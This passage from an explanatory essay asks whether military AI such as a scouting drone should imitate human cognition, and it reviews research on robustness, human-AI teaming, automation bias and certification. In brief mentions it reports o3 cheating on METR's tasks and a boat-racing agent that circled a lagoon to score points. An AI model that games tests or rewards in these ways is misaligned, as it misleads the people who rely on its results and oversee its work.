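This is stronger evidence than a comparison of existing models would be, because Muttenthaler and colleagues changed the networks and then measured the effect. But the teacher was itself a powerful network, and some of the gain may have come from its earlier training on images. Engineers could try something similar with the drone fairly easily, by training its network to group together a tank in snow, a burnt-out tank and a tank under netting, then measuring whether it finds more tanks.

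### Predictable mistakes

People may also find a human-like machine easier to predict. A drone operator knows from experience that fog makes vehicles hard to identify. If the drone struggles in the same conditions, she will know when to doubt it. Xu and colleagues tested models and people on mildly distorted pictures. When a model and a person both got a picture wrong, several models chose the same wrong answer as the person nearly as often as another person would.

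A partial resemblance to human cognition can mislead, though. An operator who sees a drone struggle in fog and do well in sunshine, as she does, may assume that it shares her other strengths and be unprepared when a new coat of paint makes it fail. A machine that makes the same mistakes as its operator is also less useful for catching them.

### Human limits

Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, question whether human thinking is good enough to copy. They work at TNO, a Dutch research institute that does much of its work for the armed forces. They put the capacity of working memory, which holds what a person is consciously thinking about, at 10 to 50 bits per second, or about three to fifteen decimal digits. People also do badly at two demanding tasks at once, and forget much of what they learn.

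Psychologists have also described more than 200 biases. A scout with confirmation bias who expects the enemy from the north may take any dust there for tanks. Korteling and colleagues trace many biases to the way the brain evolved. For example, nerve cells in the eye suppress their neighbours, which exaggerates contrasts and makes edges easier to see. Such mechanisms evolved over hundreds of millions of years for seeing and moving, but the brain has had perhaps 100,000 years to adapt them to abstract reasoning, where exaggerating a difference is a mistake. This account is plausible, though hard to test for any particular bias. If it is correct, it also explains why training people out of their biases has had little success.

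They conclude that human intelligence is one of many possible kinds, and they would rather have machines fill the gaps in human ability than reproduce it. People tend to think a task is complex if they find it hard, but multiplying two six-digit numbers takes very little computation, while recognising a friend in a photograph takes a great deal.

Some biases may be worth copying. Korteling and colleagues accept that biased reasoning often gives acceptable results in everyday life, especially when thinking takes time. A small drone also has limited time, computing power and battery charge, so a rough rule that works for a human scout might work for the drone too. They also estimate that brains use millions of times less energy than computers. Designers with a data centre have much less reason to copy the brain's shortcuts.

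### Chess

Ford and Hayes (1997), both AI researchers, wrote in *What's Wrong With HAL?* that if the aim is for a computer to win at chess, "having it think like a human is a positive disadvantage". IBM's Deep Blue had just beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second, did not get tired, and was not upset by a bad move. Ford and Hayes thought that a tool is useful because it can do something its user can't, so it has to be alien in some way. They added that Deep Blue was not completely alien, since human players also look ahead and judge the positions they might reach.

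Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded more broadly from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation have won in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but the advantage doesn't last. Sutton recalls that most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game and were dismayed when massive search beat Kasparov.

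AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind presented in 2017, is a purer example than Deep Blue. Deep Blue's makers had also given it a great deal of human chess knowledge, including a library of openings and thousands of hand-designed features for judging positions. AlphaZero started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. It examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish. In that respect it played more like a person, although nobody had designed it to.

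Sutton argues mainly against building human knowledge into machines, not against having them learn as people do. The essay ends by recommending machines that can make discoveries for themselves, which Dupoux and colleagues also want. The argument also assumes plenty of computation and data. An army can simulate millions of chess games, but it can't get a million photographs of an enemy tank that has not yet been seen in public.

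### Birds and aircraft

Aircraft are the favourite analogy of people who oppose copying. *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1995 conference talk by Hayes and Ford, gives the fullest version. For centuries inventors tried to fly like birds, with feathers and flapping wings, and some put a beak on the front. According to Hayes and Ford, progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and set themselves separate goals. The Wright brothers worked one at a time on lift, sideways balance, steering and the ratio of power to weight, and tested their ideas with box kites and other devices that no bird has. Experiments with artificial wings revealed the principle of the aerofoil, and only then could people see that a gull's wing is an aerofoil too.

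Designers of early aircraft and of image networks did take a principle from nature, but they ignored the rest. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers built gliders with wings that twisted. Convolutional networks, which are used today to process images, owe part of their layout to experiments on the visual cortex of cats, but their designers copied almost nothing else about the animal.

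Hayes and Ford accept that copying birds made sense while nobody knew how birds flew, because it was a way to find out which features mattered. The disagreement about copying human cognition is partly about whether AI is still at that stage. AI is clearly past it in chess, but people and animals are still the best working examples of coping with a situation nobody foresaw, and no theory explains that ability as well as aerodynamics explains flight.

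### What has changed since 2021

General-purpose language models have made two of Korteling and colleagues' premises outdated. The researchers expected narrow systems, each good at one task, to matter most for some time, and thought building anything more general would often be unnecessary. They also wrote that machines have difficulty interpreting human language. However, they did notice an early sign of more general systems in GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could learn a task from a handful of examples.

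Korteling and colleagues also described machines as serving people without any "hidden agenda". That description fits a calculator, but not agents like o3, which cheated on METR's tasks. Machines are not always consistent either, since the language models that advised on nuclear crises often changed their answers when asked again. Korteling and colleagues expected few misunderstandings between machines because programs can connect to each other directly, but many AI agents now communicate in ordinary sentences and can pick up a wrong goal from another agent's notes.

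Machines can also acquire human biases without anyone building them in, which is more awkward for their argument. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, gave GPT-3 a set of classic psychology problems. In one of them, people tend to judge that a politically active woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. GPT-3 made the same mistake, though possibly only because the problem was in its training data. A language model learns from what people write, so it can behave like them even if it works quite differently inside.

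The main claim of Korteling and colleagues, that human intelligence is one kind among many, has held up well. Today's language models are probably the first real example of another kind, since they are good at a very wide range of tasks but have a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike any person's.

### Does a more human-like machine hold up better?

A robust machine keeps working when its input changes, for example because of bad weather or tampering by an opponent. People are fairly robust, but the evidence is mixed on whether human-like machines are too. Most of the evidence so far comes from image networks.

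For some years, networks became more brain-like as they became more accurate. Researchers measure the resemblance by recording nerve cells in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects, while the monkey looks at pictures. They then test how well a network's internal signals predict the cells' responses to new pictures. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that the predictions improved until networks classified about 70 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories. At that point the best networks explained about half of the variation in the cells' activity. More accurate networks have done worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on a version of ImageNet, predicts the cells' activity no better than a network from 2019.

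Linsley and colleagues think that newer networks have learned their own ways of recognising things. They asked people to mark the parts of a picture that show what it is, and compared these with the parts that influenced each network. The most accurate networks differed most from people, and often relied on backgrounds or watermarks. So a network doesn't need to work like a primate brain to do well on ImageNet. But relying on watermarks is a typical shortcut, and it won't help a military system recognise enemy tanks, which don't carry them.

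For deliberate attacks, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, made the most direct comparison. They took 118 models with known scores on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure resemblance to human behaviour or to the brain. They then attacked each model by searching for the small change δ to a picture x that most increases the model's error L on the right answer y:

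maximise L(x + δ, y), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

The largest ε was 1/255, a single step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A model's robustness was the share of pictures it still classified correctly.

Average resemblance to the brain accounted for at most 13 per cent of the differences in robustness between models. Average resemblance to human behaviour accounted for 7 per cent under the weakest attack and had no statistically significant relation to robustness under the stronger ones. A buyer who knew which of two models was more human-like would therefore know very little about which was harder to fool.

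A few benchmarks correlated much more strongly with robustness. Models were more robust if their signals matched how early visual areas of the brain respond to textures, or if they went by shape when shape and texture disagreed. The paper's conclusion describes the second result as a preference for texture over shape, but the benchmarks it names for pictures with conflicting cues count shape answers. With 106 benchmarks, a few strong correlations could occur by chance, though several related ones are less likely to. The cause is also uncertain, because a training method might make a network both more robust and more reliant on shape.

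Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven models because the standard attack, which follows a network's gradients to find the most damaging change to its input, did not run properly on them. These models came closest to copying a brain mechanism, since their first stage imitates the primary visual cortex, where the brain begins to process signals from the eye. Earlier work had found them more robust, but Hoak and colleagues suspect that those tests overestimated the models' robustness for the same reason. If so, copying this part of the brain mainly made them harder to test.

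Researchers have also asked the reverse question, whether robust networks classify images as people do. The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, in which engineers alter pictures to fool the network and train it to label them correctly. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two such networks gave different labels with high confidence. One network might label a picture a garbage truck and the other a military plane. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit.

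Each of the four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time on pictures designed to make two of the networks disagree. The design largely explains this low figure. Any answer a person gave agreed with one network in the pair and disagreed with the other, so the four had to average 50 per cent. The result does show that none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the rest.

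A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the networks were a little over halfway from chance to the human level. Reznik and colleagues recommend measuring robustness and human-likeness separately. In an earlier experiment with simpler pictures, people tended to agree with a robust network rather than an ordinary one when the two differed, so robustness does seem to make networks somewhat more human-like.

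The positive result from Muttenthaler and colleagues is compatible with this. They improved how networks cope with unfamiliar photographs, whereas Hoak and colleagues measured resistance to an attacker. Muttenthaler's team also copied one specific feature of human cognition, the way people group objects, and checked whether it helped. An army that wants a robust drone can do the same, but it would be unwise to buy a drone just because it scores well for human-likeness.

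### Pilots that had to act like people

In the 1990s the US military wanted simulated battles with tens of thousands of vehicles and aircraft, far more than it could find people to operate. Simple automated opponents already existed, but *Intelligent Automated Agents for Flight Training Simulators* (Jones, Tambe and colleagues, 1993) reports that trainee pilots quickly recognised them and exploited their known weaknesses. A trainee could then learn to beat the program without learning to beat a person. The researchers wanted automated pilots that trainees could not tell from human ones.

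They built it in Soar, a cognitive architecture, which is a program that fixes how memory, goals and decisions work across all tasks. Allen Newell, who co-wrote the Logic Theorist, had proposed Soar as the basis for a single theory of human cognition. When Soar can't carry out a goal directly, it sets up a smaller goal and works on that. "Intercept the aircraft" might lead to "get into position for a missile shot", then to a turn, and finally to a movement of the stick.

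Jones and colleagues interviewed former pilots and radar officers, and gave the program both their tactics and the reasons for them. For instance, a pilot attacking an aircraft that is flying a steady course keeps some distance to one side of its path. If the long- and medium-range missiles miss, this leaves room to turn in behind it for a short-range shot. A program that has this reason can work out a new approach if something unexpected spoils the first one, which a program with only the rule can't do.

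They also wanted the automated pilot to have human weaknesses, such as limited attention and slower thinking during a hard turn. The system that grew out of this work, TacAir-Soar, could not make its aircraft turn more tightly than a human body could stand. Unlike a human pilot, it received altitudes and radar contacts as numbers and symbols, so it did not have to see anything. In a large exercise in 1994 it shot down people flying in simulators. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and Nielsen, 1998) reports that in another exercise three years later it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break. This is good evidence that it could do the job for long periods, but weaker evidence that it flew like a person. Testing that would require pilots to try to tell it apart from a human.

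Hayes and Ford had made fun of a similar kind of imitation. In a contest based on the Turing test, one program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford compared such tricks to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They were right about programs that answer questions, but a training opponent needs to imitate human behaviour. Sutton's lesson is less useful here for the same reason. More computation would probably have produced a pilot that won more often, but the trainees would have practised against an opponent unlike any real enemy.

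### Pilots that only had to win

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest between air-combat programs from eight teams. The winner, from a small company, Heron Systems, then fought an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot in a simulator, with guns only, and won all five rounds. Heron had trained it by reinforcement learning, mostly on an enormous number of simulated fights.

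Paul Scharre describes the program's tactics in *Four Battlegrounds*. It repeatedly flew almost straight at its opponent and fired just before the two aircraft passed. Human pilots avoid this shot because they have only a fraction of a second to aim, the risk of collision is serious, and Air Force rules forbid it in training. The program could aim precisely in that time and had no fear of colliding. A designer who had insisted on human-like flying would have removed the program's greatest advantage.

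The contest was narrow, however. If the two sides had been equally good, the program would have won all five rounds about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵), so luck is an unlikely explanation, but it faced only one human pilot. It also received the exact position and speed of its opponent, which no real aircraft can count on, and collisions in the simulation put no lives at risk. Like the boat that circled in the lagoon, the program had found an effective way to score under the rules it was given, but only flight tests could show whether it was also a good way to fight.

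DARPA's next step was the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI programs flew it on 21 test flights, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its software. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, and aircraft closing at that speed would cover the distance in just over a second. DARPA said the safety pilots on board the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights, but it did not say which aircraft won.

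These programs had to obey the safety rules that human pilots follow in training. They could choose manoeuvres in ways no person would, as long as they kept a safe distance and behaved acceptably around an aircraft with somebody in it. So the designers required human-like behaviour only in a few respects that mattered to the people nearby. Because of the safety rules, the flights could not show whether Heron's head-on attack would work in a real fight.

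### Which purposes call for likeness

An army needs a machine that behaves like a person, mistakes included, when it wants to predict how people will react, such as when the machine plays the enemy or tests camouflage. To test whether netting will hide a tank from enemy scouts, the army needs a vision model that misses what people miss, but testing the netting against enemy drones requires a network like the one those drones use.

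A machine that works among people has to predict what they will do, which is different from thinking like them. A driverless car should expect a child to run into the road after a ball, so its world model needs to include how children behave. But the car should not be as easily distracted as a child or an adult driver. It also has to signal, keep its distance and brake in ways other drivers can anticipate, however it reaches its decisions.

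A system that perceives as people do is at a disadvantage when its task is to notice what people overlook. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the strange strategies of the most accurate networks may be valuable for analysing medical images, which human vision did not evolve to read. The same could be true of sonar or radar signals. For such tasks, designers have good reason to let training find whatever features work, and then to check that those features are not shortcuts like the watermark.

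The scouting drone needs a mixture of these. Its designers might copy the way people group vehicles and their habit of looking again when unsure, since either could help the drone in unfamiliar terrain. They have no reason to copy a human scout's short memory or her expectation that the enemy will come from the north.

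## Do the differences help or hinder the people who work with the machine?

A scouting drone usually works with a person, such as an analyst at headquarters who checks its reports against the pictures. If the two make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's. Experiments confirm that such corrections are possible, but people usually miss most of them because they can't tell when to trust the machine over their own judgment.

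### What different errors are worth

The scout and the drone in the earlier example each err on 20 of 100 images. If they only have to answer "vehicle" or "no vehicle", how much they can gain from working together depends on how many of their errors they share, which error consistency (κ) measures.

| Overlap of errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Correct if somebody always believes the right one | Correct if somebody believes the right one three times in four |
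| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent (κ = 0) | 4 | 32 | 96 | 88 |
| κ = 0.31 | 9 | 22 | 91 | 85.5 |
| Identical (κ = 1) | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

A disagreement also tells headquarters which images deserve a second look. Nothing draws attention to the images on which both are wrong.

Somebody still has to settle each disagreement. If that person believes the right side a share q of the time, then

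team accuracy = share both get right + q × share on which they disagree

If the errors are independent, this equals 0.64 + 0.32q. Choosing between the scout and the drone by coin toss (q = 0.5) gives 0.80, the same as either achieves alone. Combining their reports therefore improves accuracy only if the choice between them is better than chance when they disagree.

Disagreements are harder to resolve well when one partner is more accurate. Suppose engineers improve the drone until it errs on only 10 images, still independently of the scout. The two now disagree on 26 images, and the drone is right on 18 of them. Always believing the drone gives 90 correct answers, so choosing case by case is worthwhile only if the chooser is right in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements, or 69 per cent. A scout who overrules this drone on a hunch will probably make the team less accurate than the drone alone.

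### When a formula does the choosing

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and five image networks classify 1,200 photographs at four strengths of visual noise. People rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and the networks gave a probability for each of the 16 possible categories. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each to choose a category.

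The underlying scores of a person and a network correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people or two networks. Mixed pairs were therefore often the most accurate. Pairing a person with a network could improve accuracy more than pairing them with a second person, even when the network was the less accurate partner. But the partners had to be fairly close in accuracy, and the weakest network did not always help more than a second person did.

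Much of the gain came from using each partner's confidence. Under the heaviest noise, mixed pairs were right 74.8 per cent of the time when the model could use both partners' confidence and their habitual confusions between categories, and 63.6 per cent of the time without that information. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) bases a theory on the same two factors, the correlation between the partners' errors and how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

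The networks were older, and the model had learned from images whose correct answers the researchers knew. An army in a new theatre of war may not have such images. The result still bears directly on whether to copy human vision, because Steyvers and colleagues point out that a good adviser should be as independent of the person as possible, while an accurate model of human vision would make the same mistakes as the person.

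### When a person does the choosing

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reported each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Human-AI teams did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

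The first comparison is easy to win. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* observes that if the AI is better at the task than the person, the person can improve just by always following its advice. It is then unclear why the person is there, unless law or ethics requires it.

Teams of people and AI did better than the person alone when the person was the better partner (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. In one set of experiments they cite, people alone were right about photographs of birds 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent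 and the team 69 per cent.

The formula for team accuracy gives a rough estimate of how often people sided with the correct partner in a disagreement, assuming the partners' errors were independent. The bird-watchers did so about 86 per cent of the time and needed 61 per cent to match the better partner's accuracy. The review readers did so about 60 per cent of the time but needed 69 per cent.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results) and worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that also measured the AI alone). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so individual numbers may be wrong, but the pattern is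 the same in two largely separate sets of experiments. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory but plausible, because dividing the work leaves fewer disagreements to settle.

People and machines do sometimes perform better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed a simulated stock of goods with advice from a language model scored about 10 per cent higher than whichever of the two did better alone. A standard ordering formula supported the people, the model and the teams, so the teams relied on more than a person and a model.

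### Help that spreads the machine's errors

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and over 420 people on questions about subjects including science, long documents and deception. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, which limited how much they could improve on its answers. Choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy from the model's 68.9 per cent to 69.3. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when a person should take over.

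*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI models on 3,957 tasks of checking AI systems, such as spotting an unsafe plan. Groups of three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 65.3 per cent. On 12.7 per cent of the tasks the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0 per cent. (These figures imply a κ of about 0.39.) A second AI model would have been a less useful partner than people, because the two models tested shared more of their errors with each other than with people. But across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for choosing between the human and AI answers averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better partner.

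Some people also saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, with a short reason for each. Their overall accuracy was 61.7 per cent, compared with 62.5 per cent for people who did not see the list. On the tasks that Sonnet had got wrong, however, their accuracy was only 20.6 per cent, compared with 36.7. People who saw the list agreed with the model more often when it was right and corrected it less often when it was wrong. They also recognised fewer unsafe plans, 81.2 per cent compared with 89.7. Because the comparison is between groups, it does not prove that the list caused these differences, but it suggests that a team can lose its main asset, people's ability to correct the model's errors, with little change in its overall score.

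If an analyst marks the picture before she sees the drone's report, any errors in her marks are not copied from the report. This takes more time, and she still has to decide what to do when her marks differ from the report.

### Friend or enemy?

Military crews have made fatal mistakes both by trusting automated systems too much, which researchers call automation bias, and by trusting them too little, which they call algorithm aversion. In 2003 US Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, in part because their automated identification failed and established practice favoured the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

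*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment on this question, with 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Each person learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by a few features, practised five times with feedback, and then classified ten aircraft in 7 or 10 seconds each, with some features partly or wholly hidden. After most answers, they received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and people could change their answer after receiving it.

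They did so 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

But a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. People got an average of 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft right, and guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is practically guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's.

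The follow-up in *What is Human in Judgment?* gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first experiment. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of cases and the public in 9.0 per cent. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the public changed theirs almost equally often for both.

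Both groups seemed to reject correct advice far more often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of cases. These figures are probably too high, because there were almost exactly as many cases as easier rounds with AI advice. The cases therefore seem to include those where people kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a less reassuring result. In a simulated drone mission, 135 people briefly saw eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to recall the symbol on one of them. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their judgement 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, from 72.1 per cent for first answers overall. The image reappeared without its symbol, so they could not check their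 answer, and they never learned who had been right. Giving way was therefore more understandable than in the aircraft task. An analyst with a blurred picture and little time may be in a similar position.

### Judging the machine by one's own mind

An operator who has watched a person do something difficult can assume that the person can also do easier things of the same kind, but this assumption often fails with a machine.

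Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a language model's right and wrong answers to other questions. People generalised in predictable ways, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes had encouraged them to trust it on questions it got wrong. Those models are now old, but better ones could have the same effect for the same reason.

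The assumption can also produce too little trust. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reviews research reporting that people tend to judge what an AI can see by their own eyesight, and that they underestimate a reliable detector after it misses something that looks easy to them. An operator may switch off a drone that missed one obvious tank, even if it finds more tanks than she does.

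Human-like design can strengthen these habits. In a second experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, people trusted the most human-like robot slightly more than the least human-like one, although both gave random advice. But in the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants doubted that a robot adviser understood right and wrong, and none reported following it blindly. People may act differently under pressure than they report.

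There is also a reasonable case for making machines more human-like. Teamwork depends on anticipating a partner, and people have a lifetime of practice at anticipating other people. Korteling and colleagues, who otherwise oppose copying human intelligence, accept that social intelligence would help machines deal with people, for example in health care. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) gives some indirect support. Teams with a supposed AI member did worse than all-human teams on the harder tasks, although a human expert was secretly controlling the "AI". If believing that a teammate is a machine disrupts coordination, a machine that behaves more like a person might restore some of it. But this finding about people's beliefs does not show that a human-like interface would have helped.

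Designers can probably make a machine easier to work with without making it sound more certain than it should. For example, a drone can announce "turning north" in plain words without using a calm, assured voice to report a shape it has barely detected.

### Can training correct this?

Korteling and colleagues propose "Intelligence Awareness" training for people who work with advanced AI, for example in military teams. Trainees would learn how the AI's abilities differ from their own, so that they stop using their own minds as a model for it. They would learn, for instance, that a task can be easy for a person and hard for a machine, and that tested performance is a better basis for trust than a convincing explanation. Korteling and colleagues expect a team whose members have different biases to be better and safer than one whose members share them, but think that people may need extra training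 to deal with the mismatch.

They proposed this training without testing it. In the same paper, they argue that awareness courses are unlikely to do much against ingrained biases. Judging other minds by one's own looks like one of those biases, so the training may not work. But learning specific facts about a particular drone may be easier than unlearning a general habit.

The evidence that such training works is indirect. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and they followed bad advice less often than the public did. But the cadets also scored 77 per cent in practice, against 52 per cent for the public, and took part three years after the public did. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but the training wasn't randomly assigned, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it caused the difference.

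Experience with feedback may matter more than lessons. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). A typical study gave people 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on their answers. Where people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, teams did worse than the better partner (g = −0.31). Where they received both, teams tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the range of uncertainty includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback alone. Berger and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tobias Rieger and others (2025), in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance on a control task. This is perhaps the closest thing to a test of Korteling's idea, though a short explanation is much less than a course.

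In war, feedback comes late or not at all, so an analyst working with a drone may never learn whether a shape under the trees was a tank. Exercises can provide this feedback because the organisers know where they put the tanks. But what the analyst learns about the drone in an exercise may no longer be true after engineers retrain it.

### Measuring the team

To find out whether a drone helps its analysts, an army has to test the drone alone, the analysts alone and the two together on comparable images. The team's accuracy should be the main result. Counting how often analysts correct the drone's errors, and how often they replace its correct reports with wrong ones, helps to explain that result.

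Asking analysts how much they trust the drone is a poor substitute, and so is counting how often they accept its reports. Suppose the drone is right in 80 of 100 reports and an analyst accepts 80. She may have accepted all the correct reports and none of the false ones. Or she may have accepted 64 correct and 16 false ones, as she would on average if she picked them at random. A better measure of whether her trust follows the drone's reliability is

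share of correct reports accepted − share of false reports accepted

which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The test has to include snow, decoys and anything else that makes the drone fail, or there will be too few false reports to calculate it.

Analysts also need testing without the drone after they have worked with it for a while. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. An analyst and a drone that began with different blind spots may come to share them.

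## Is human performance the right pass mark?

Once an army has measured how well a scouting drone does its job, somebody has to decide whether that is good enough. The obvious standard is a trained scout's performance, which is a sensible minimum for many jobs. But a drone that equals a scout's score can still be a worse choice, because the score covers only the situations in the test, and a hundred drones with the same design can all make the same mistake at once.

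### What the Pentagon recommends

The US Department of Defense recommends two practices that borrow from the way armed forces qualify people. One is to set human performance standards, which use the measures trained operators already have to meet as a baseline for the machine. If a scout has to find 80 per cent of the vehicles on a training range within two hours, the drone must do the same. Testers then find out early where it falls short, and commanders know roughly what performance to expect.

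The department acknowledges the method's limits. The method assumes that standards for human operators exist and are relevant to the machine, which may not be true. Some standards depend on expert judgement, so two examiners may apply them differently. Standards are also hard to adapt to abilities that people lack. M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, gives an example in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Even an attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react, which is why some defences against incoming rockets are allowed to fire by themselves. People are often too slow for this job, so a human gunner's score would be a poor baseline.

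The other practice, task-based certification, qualifies a system in stages, as trainees are qualified. Testers judge whether the system can carry out a task that its mission depends on, rather than whether it meets each technical requirement. They split the task into smaller parts and measure qualities such as accuracy, speed and safety. The system can then enter service for a few tasks and gain more certificates as it matures, while testers withhold certificates for anything it can't yet do reliably. According to the department, realistic scenarios take a lot of time and money, and judging complex decisions remains partly subjective. The method also assumes that the system will keep improving, which some applications don't need.

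*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) sketches how staged licensing might work for a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight path. Wind pushes the drone off course and spoils its estimate of its own speed, which is most dangerous near trees and utility poles. Its first licence would therefore cover only light winds over flat ground. Later licences would add either stronger winds or obstacles, and only the last would cover both. An examiner would probably trust a person who drives well at night and well in the rain to drive on a rainy night, but a machine needs separate evidence that it can handle the combination.

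Staged licences also suit people better than machines because people improve with practice. Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, of the University of Michigan, argue that driving in good weather might prepare a teenager for bad weather but does not prepare an automated car, which needs new software from its manufacturer (reported in Fortune, 2015). Retraining can also make a system worse at tasks it has already learned, so a drone that has learned to work in snow might have to requalify for sunny weather. Tate and colleagues recommend periodic recertification for systems that learn.

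### What a driving test takes for granted

A driving test usually takes less than an hour and includes no burst tyre or brake failure, yet people who pass it may drive for decades. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explains why this works in *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020). Applicants have to show that they know the rules, can see and can handle a car, but they also have to prove their age, so a 12-year-old who drives perfectly doesn't get a licence. Being a 16-year-old human is taken as evidence of much that the examiner does not test, such as foreseeing consequences and becoming more careful when unsure.

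The eyesight, common sense and wish to stay alive that help a person pass a driving test will also help on an icy road. A machine may have passed for other reasons, such as having learned what dry roads look like. If those reasons don't apply on ice, its test result doesn't predict how it will drive there. The same score therefore justifies licensing a machine for a narrower range of conditions than a person.

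Some invented numbers show how much of an examiner's confidence can come from outside the test. Suppose 95 per cent of human applicants would behave sensibly in situations the test doesn't cover, but only 30 per cent of candidate machines would. Among both people and machines, nine in ten of the sensible candidates pass the test, and so do half of the others. The share of successful candidates who are sensible is then

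people: 0.95 × 0.9 / (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.97

machines: 0.30 × 0.9 / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.5) = 0.44

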